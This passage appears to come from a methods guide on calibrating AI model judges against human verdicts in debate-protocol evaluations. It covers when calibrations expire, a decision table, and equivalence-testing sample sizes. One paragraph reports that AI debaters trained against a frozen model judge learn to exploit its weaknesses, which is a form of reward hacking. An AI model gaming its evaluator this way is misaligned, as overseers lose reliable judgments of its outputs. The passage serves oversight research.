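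More model verdicts on the new protocol do not solve this problem either, because they determine only P(F = 1), which depends on the three unknowns a, b and θ. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found a similar limit for judges that compare pairs of answers. Such a judge's choices cannot show whether it favours long answers or whether the long answers are better, and 26 times as many comparisons did not help. They therefore use a small set of trusted labels for each judge and task to decide whether to apply a correction.

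### What makes a calibration expire

**A new version of the model judge** changes a and b, but this is the easiest problem to fix. The human verdicts remain valid, and Fiedler points out that teams only have to run the new judge on the transcripts people have already judged. Teams should therefore keep every calibration transcript. They also need to record the exact model version and prompt, or they may not notice that the judge has changed.

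**New debaters** produce transcripts that people have not seen. The difference between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as debaters was much bigger with model judges than with human judges, so a calibration made with one debater could easily be wrong for the other. The risk is greatest when a team chose the new debaters for their success with the same model judge, because that selects for arguments that persuade that model.

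Harder questions can change the error rates even if neither judge changes. Suppose half of the debates are easy and half are hard, and that people and the model are each right in 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, with independent mistakes within each group. Both are right 80% of the time, a is 0.83 and b is 0.31. If the share of hard debates rises to 60%, both accuracies fall to 77%. The true a falls only to 0.80, but correcting with the old a and b gives an estimated human accuracy of 59%, a fall of 21 points instead of three. Assuming a constant gap between people and the model would have given the right answer here, although it fails on Khan and colleagues' data.

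Reusing a human calibration is riskiest when the AI system has been trained against the model judge, because training rewards the system for finding the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frozen judge's correlation with the answer key fell steadily during training without debate and held up much longer with debate. A calibration from before training measures the judge only on arguments that had not yet been optimised to persuade it.

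### When to collect new human verdicts

If anything has changed in the text that people would read, or in the people whose accuracy the claim concerns, the team needs new human verdicts before it reports human accuracy.

| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Only the number of transcripts, all from the same pool | Keep the calibration and use PPI |
| The model judge or its prompt | Rerun the new judge on every transcript, including those people have judged |
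| The protocol, the debaters or the kind of question | Have people judge a random sample of the new transcripts |
| The debaters, through training against the judge | Have people judge a random sample from the trained debaters |
| The population of human judges | Recruit from the new population |

Screening doesn't justify reusing a correction either. When the same pair of error rates is applied to every protocol and J is positive, the corrected estimate increases linearly with the model's accuracy, so the protocols stay in the same order. A team that wants a ranking can use the uncorrected figures.

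A team might still hope to show that its error rates are stable and then reuse them. Finding no significant difference between two protocols doesn't show this, because a small sample can miss a large difference. In the mathematics part of Fiedler's study, the 95% interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero with both judges. But the shared correction put one model 6 to 9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead, and both intervals for that gap excluded zero.

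Equivalence testing requires positive evidence that two values are close. The team first sets a margin, the largest difference it can tolerate, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus and plus that margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a difference above the positive margin and one to rule out a difference below the negative margin.

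The margin has to follow from the error that the team can accept in θ. If the new protocol's rates differ from the old ones by Δa and Δb, the corrected estimate is wrong by

(θΔa − (1 − θ)Δb) / J.

With θ = 0.86 and J = 0.445, a two-point difference in a shifts the estimate by almost four points. Even if a were identical in the two protocols, a team would need about 7,900 human verdicts per protocol to show with 80% power that the two values are within two points of each other. Showing that the values of b are within ten points of each other would take about 2,800 verdicts per protocol, because people are wrong in only 14% of the debates. A direct comparison of debate and consultancy needs only 218 verdicts per protocol when human accuracy is 88% and 78%, respectively.

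Passing such a test for debate and consultancy would also leave a third protocol untested. To justify reusing a calibration for protocols in general, a team would have to calibrate a sample of them and measure how much the gap between the model judge and human judges varies. Khan and colleagues' two gaps, 12 and 24 points, have a standard deviation of 8.5. If ten calibrated protocols had the same standard deviation, the 95% prediction interval for an eleventh protocol's gap would still extend about 20 points on either side of the mean.
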